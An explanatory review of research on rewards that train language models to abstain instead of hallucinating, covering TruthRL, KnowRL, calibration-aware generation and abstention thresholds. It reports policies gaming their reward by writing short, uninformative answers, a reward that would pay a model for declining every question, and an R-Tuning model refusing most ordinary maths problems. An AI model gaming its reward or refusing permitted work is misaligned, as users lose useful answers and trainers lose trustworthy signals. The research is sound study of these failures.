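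Even that reward failed when the KL penalty was too weak. With β at 0.001, the policy earned high rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The paper does not name the model in this test, but it lists a β of 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the failure may have occurred in the smaller model.

In theory, the two values should give almost the same policy, because both practically eliminate failing answers. But the formula assumes that the policy can select exactly the answers that pass. A network that can't reliably tell true long answers from false ones can still raise its pass rate by writing less, and a stronger penalty discourages it from shortening its answers too much. The penalty, as well as the reward, therefore protected against overly short answers.

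### An outside comparison

*Only Say What You Know*, a May 2026 paper from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, compares the same two kinds of reward. Its VeriScore reward includes terms for relevance and detail, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives averages over five sets of long-answer questions. The last row for each model shows the paper's own method, calibration-aware generation.

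| Model and training | Precision | Recall | VeriScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, full VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, calibration-aware | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all-or-nothing reward | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
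| Llama-3.1-8B, calibration-aware | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

The two rewards produced almost identical F1 scores. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B's precision rose by only 2.4 points, whereas unsupported claims fell by 24.4 points in the original experiment. Llama's recall improved but its precision did not, the opposite of what happened with Qwen3-8B's biographies.

The experiments used different questions and graders, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Still, the results cast doubt on whether the large original gain would carry over to other set-ups. They also provide no evidence that an all-or-nothing reward is better than a VeriScore reward with all its terms.

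Calibration-aware generation trains the model on examples by ordinary next-token training, without a reward. To make the examples, a program scores each step of the model's reasoning with VeriScore and labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from the reliable steps. After training, the model labels its own reasoning without searching the web.

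The researchers switched some of the labels to test whether they affected the answers. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. The selective approach worked far better than declining whole requests. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to abstain had an F1 of only 30.2, because declining a request for a long answer also discards the parts the model would have got right.

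### When guessing pays

A model cannot partly answer a short question, so it must either answer or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need to be able to abstain. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the training examples about such facts cover a fact that appears only once, a model whose probabilities match its training data will get roughly a fifth or more of these facts wrong. A model that answers only what it knows and otherwise says "I don't know" avoids these errors.

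But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining on average, however small p is, so training on such a reward gives a model no incentive to abstain.

More generally, let a right answer earn a, abstention b and a wrong answer c. Answering earns p × a + (1 − p) × c on average, which is more than b when

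p > (b − c) / (a − c).

The next table applies this to several rewards, including those in *TruthRL* and in *KnowRL*, by Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025). It leaves out any terms for format or reasoning.

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
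| Ren and colleagues | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

The last row is an extreme case. Under the all-or-nothing reward, abstaining always earns at least as much as answering, so a policy could get the full reward by declining every question. Only the KL penalty and the starting model's tendency to answer discourage the policy from abstaining every time.

Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence threshold t for answering by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% requires 9. They recommend stating the threshold in the question, much as some exams announce a penalty for wrong answers. When no threshold is stated, models apply their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma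 27B's threshold is 38.6%, which would be the right choice if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63 points.

### TruthRL: +1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL*, from Meta and two American universities, trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG's test questions with the web pages supplied. R-Tuning is ordinary training in which "I don't know" is the target for questions the model never got right in 256 attempts.

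| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Ordinary training on the answers | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The two-value reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention, as the formula predicts. Adding a middle value for abstention halved the wrong answers but also reduced correct ones by 3.7 points.

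The policy does not need to state its confidence for this to work, because the sampled group provides an estimate of it. Suppose four samples include one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. Their mean reward is −0.25, so abstaining has an advantage of +0.25 before any division by the spread. If the group instead has two right answers, one "I don't know" and one wrong answer, the mean is +0.25 and abstaining has an advantage of −0.25. "I don't know" becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% rule. *TruthRL* says that abstention is penalised in any group that includes a right answer, but the first group here is a counterexample.

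On questions without web pages, most of the benefit came from abstaining more often. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its right answers from 32.1% to 31.0%. With documents supplied, right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. Their overall score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

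| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

Models trained with higher thresholds abstained more often, as they should. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 of wrong ones, so about 63% of the additional withheld answers were right. This fits the theory well, since the additional answers withheld should be those with a confidence between 50% and 75%. Between the first two rows, only 13% of the additional withheld answers were right, less than the 25% to 50% that the theory predicts. The rows come from separate training runs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

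The neutral reward has the best overall score partly because that score also counts abstention as 0. If each "I don't know" were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would lead 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which differs between a quiz and medical advice.

Two versions with more complicated rewards did not improve the overall score. One gave +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and the average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers suggest this happened because labels fixed before training become outdated as the model learns. The other added a reward for good reasoning, which they tried in three forms without success.

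The trained model also transferred well to school mathematics. It answered 84.6% of problems correctly, compared with 83.0% before training, while the R-Tuning model said "I don't know" to 91.3% of them. But on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, the two main models had slightly negative overall scores, with and without documents, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have done better.

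The team repeated the method with a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship at the time. On average, Llama gave fewer wrong answers (21.0% against 28.3%) but also fewer right ones (about 51% against 65%). GPT-5 had the better overall score, 36.8 against 29.9, so Llama is the better choice only for users who mind errors much more than missing answers.

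### More refusals without better judgement

Ren and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, also wanted to correct false reasoning. Besides the reward for the final answer, their policy gets up to 1 point depending on the share of facts in its reasoning that an external knowledge base supports.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions. After training, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. They describe this as the model learning to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But the percentages imply that it gave five right answers both before and after training. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%, far below the 67% at which answering starts to earn more reward on average than refusing. A model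 that refused whenever it was likely to be wrong would have refused nearly all of these questions.

The fact-checking term contributed little to the fall in errors. Without it, 60.7% of answers were wrong, and with it but without any reward for the final answer, 80.7% were wrong, so most of the improvement came from the points for refusing. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model at first refused more often, then returned to guessing, and finished with 78.7% wrong answers. They call this reward hacking, but by the threshold formula, guessing is the best response to that reward.

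*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training the answering model by reinforcement learning with leaving it unchanged and using a separate selector to decide whether to show its answer. The experiments used Qwen3-14B, with a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −τ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above τ. Each question included the value of τ, and the tests used values that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

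Four versions of reinforcement learning, each run three times, produced no consistent gains. The selector did better. It is a copy of the model with a small set of extra parameters, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Terven and colleagues compared it with a simpler filter based on the original model's estimate that its answer was correct. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to more questions than the filter did (30.9% compared with 20.2%), and a smaller share of those answers were wrong (14.5% compared with 23.0%).

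This does not refute *TruthRL*, because the reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and updated a small set of parameters, while the selector learned from 2,000 questions. On unfamiliar questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, the selector beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining.
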